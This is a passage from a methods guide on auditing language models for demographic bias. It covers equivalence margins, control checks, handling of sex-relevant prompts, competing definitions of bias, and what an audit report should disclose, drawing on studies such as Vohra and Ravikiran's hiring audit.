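A nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a difference large enough to matter, as Vohra and Ravikiran's audit shows. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race or gender was significant after correction. They then tested whether they could rule out a racial penalty in hiring as large as one an earlier study had reported for charitable aid, 0.067 positions in a ranking of four. With their first sample, they could rule out only penalties above 0.174 positions. After they collected 12,000 more rankings of individual applications, that limit fell to 0.052, which ruled out a penalty of 0.067. For loans and medical care, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232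 positions, so they describe a penalty of 0.067 there as "neither detected nor excluded".

The researchers took the margin from the earlier finding, so the result shows that any hiring penalty is smaller than the published one, but not that it is harmless. They disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first estimate.

### Choosing the margin

The best basis for a margin is what the difference means to the people affected. *Making 'null effects' informative* uses the example of back pain scored on a 100 mm scale, where patients start to say they feel slightly better at a 9 mm improvement. An auditor could similarly show people pairs of job-offer answers and find the smallest salary difference that changes what they would ask for.

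Other methods are easier but harder to defend. When researchers have no practical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect their sample can reliably test. With 50 answers per gender, that margin would be about 29 points, so a true 22-point gap would count as harmless. *Relative Bias* (2025) derives its threshold from how much a set of baseline models differ from one another. This threshold can identify an unusual model but would miss a bias that all the models share.

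The margin should also be in units readers understand. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) required a detection model's accuracy on male and female speakers to differ by no more than 2 percentage points, with 99 percent confidence. Readers can judge whether that limit is reasonable, which would be difficult with a limit of 0.02 on an embedding distance.

The auditor can also report the narrowest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. This margin is the size of the gap plus 1.645 standard errors, which gives 38, 20, 3.5 and 1.8 points for the four results in the table. Readers can then apply their own standard, and the auditor can't choose a convenient margin after seeing the result.

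### Checking the whole procedure

Before trusting a result that shows a difference or rules one out, the auditor should run the full procedure on cases with a known answer, including the placebo pairs and planted differences described earlier. For an equivalence test, the auditor can plant an 8-point gap and check that the procedure rarely classifies it as within 5 points.

Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50 in their medical rankings, and their method estimated them as 0.03, 0.08, 0.19 and 0.48. The intervals for the two smallest included zero. The penalty they wanted to rule out was 0.067, which falls between those two, so these controls don't show that the method could detect it. Their equivalence test for hiring is much better evidence.

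When four applications differed only in the race suggested by the name, the models ranked all four equally every time. In another control, they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Equal ranks therefore don't show anything specific about how the models treat race, because the models tie any applications with the same content.

Both groups also need to receive the same material. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's extra tests, a scheduling error gave applicants with Black names weaker applications. Their average rating under the original wording was 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the applications given to those with White names. The error created an apparent racial gap of 0.32 rating points, and comparing the same applications reduced it to 0.01. A gender audit can go wrong in the same way if the model refuses different prompts for men and women and the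 auditor drops the refusals, because the remaining answers then concern different questions.

Prompts that should get different answers for women and men can test the entire process, including whether the model detects the user's gender. One such prompt asks which cancer screenings to have at 50. If the procedure finds no difference, the auditor should read the answers, because the model may have wrongly given both users the same advice. For example, Wang and colleagues report that Claude gave the same military fitness requirements for men and women.

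Each of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks has 1,000 questions that call for treating groups differently and 1,000 that call for treating them equally. A model's "difference awareness" is the share of the first kind for which it picks the correct group, with one third expected from guessing. "Contextual awareness" measures whether it differentiates only when it should. A gender audit needs both kinds of check, because a procedure that flags every prompt would pass the first one perfectly.

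### Keeping sex-relevant prompts out of the main count

The overall rate of differences is hard to interpret if it includes warranted ones. Suppose an audit has 1,000 prompts, and sex is relevant to 100 of them. If the answers differ on all 100 and on 45 of the other 900, the overall rate is 14.5 percent, but the rate among prompts where gender shouldn't matter is 5 percent. Young and Matthews separated out sex-linked medical cases for this reason.

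Wrongly excluding prompts can hide bias. An auditor who treats childcare and parental leave as women's topics might drop every prompt that mentions them and miss some of the differences that Born and colleagues found. Excluding all chest-pain prompts because heart attack symptoms can differ by sex would hide the bias if women got advice to wait and men got advice to call an ambulance.

Wrongly excluding prompts can also make bias look one-sided. Suppose women get worse advice on 30 prompts and men on another 30. If the auditor drops 15 of the prompts where men do worse, because those prompts concern custody or military service, women appear to be disadvantaged twice as often as men.

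To limit both errors, people who know the subject should classify the prompts before anyone sees the answers, and write down what difference they expect and why. They can use Wang and colleagues' distinction between descriptive and normative questions. For example, whether pregnancy might explain abdominal pain is descriptive, while whether to warn a woman that employers may react badly if she negotiates is partly normative. Prompts that people classify differently should go in a separate group, so that readers can see the rate with and without them.

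It is often better to exclude only the part of an answer where a gender difference is warranted. For the abdominal-pain prompt, the auditor could disregard a suggested pregnancy test but still compare how urgently the model tells each user to see a doctor.

### Which differences count

Auditors who agree on a gap's size and on which prompts to include still disagree about what to count as bias. Some count any systematic difference, some count only differences in quality or opportunity, and others count only harmful stereotypes.

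Counting every systematic difference avoids relying on the auditor's sense of what is harmful. It also catches steering that users can't detect from a single answer, such as the way models directed women towards flexibility and men towards pay in Born and colleagues' experiments. Born and colleagues also respond to the defence that the models only predict what each gender prefers, noting that those preferences can change. They cite research in which gender differences in stated preferences for family-friendly terms shrank once people saw the long-term cost in pay. The drawback of counting every difference is that it includes harmless ones, such as a story whose main character shares the user's gender. Eloundou and colleagues note that some personalisation might make answers more useful, but that a name is an unreliable guide to a person's gender.

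Others would count a difference only if it gives one gender worse information or fewer opportunities. Answers can differ without leaving either user worse off, and forbidding all differences can be absurd. Wang and colleagues criticise one benchmark for expecting a person to be equally willing to date people of any gender. But general quality ratings can miss lost opportunities. An answer about parental leave and one about stock options may be equally accurate and clear, yet lead to different careers.

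One argument for counting only harmful stereotypes is that they add to an existing disadvantage. Wang and colleagues based one of their benchmarks on the premise that a false assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype. This approach also leaves room for useful personalisation. However, it misses harm that doesn't fit a familiar stereotype, such as refusing men's health questions more often than women's, and people disagree about what counts as a stereotype.

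The choice of definition can greatly change the reported rate. In their study of ChatGPT, Eloundou and colleagues found significant differences in style but not in quality, and harmful stereotypes in fewer than 0.1 percent of pairs. The next table applies the three definitions to an invented audit of 1,000 prompts, 100 of which have a confirmed difference.

| Confirmed difference | Prompts | Any difference | Quality or opportunity | Harmful stereotype |
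|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly longer answers, same advice | 60 | Yes | No | No |
| Lower salaries suggested to women | 20 | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Extra childcare advice for women, nothing left out | 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| More refusals for men | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Rate** | | **10%** | **3%** | **1% or 3%** |

The stereotype rate isn't always the lowest. The rankings in Born and colleagues' second experiment followed gender stereotypes, but a judge scoring accuracy and clarity might have found nothing wrong with them. A definition based on quality or opportunity therefore works for career advice only if it also covers which options an answer leaves out or puts last.

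### What to report

Others can check an audit if its report states

- the full prompts, dated model versions, dates of the calls, temperature, system prompt and number of answers per prompt
- the distance measure, coding rules or judge's instructions, and which of these the auditor fixed in advance
- every comparison the auditor ran, the correction used and the rule for stopping
- each gap in natural units, with its direction, its confidence interval and the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect
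- the harmless margin and the reason for it
- the results for placebo pairs, planted differences and sex-relevant prompts
- the excluded prompts, the reasons for excluding them and the result with them included
- the number of differences of each type, so that readers can apply another definition of bias.

A study should report refusals separately for each gender. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) left refusals and unclear answers out of its bias scores but reported their rates separately, so readers can see whether a model refuses one group more often.

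The report should also disclose departures from the plan. Vohra and Ravikiran turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't allow this. They kept five later extensions separate from the 36 planned comparisons and described the scheduling error in full. They released their code, prompts and raw responses, so a reader who prefers a stricter margin can redo the analysis without querying the models again.
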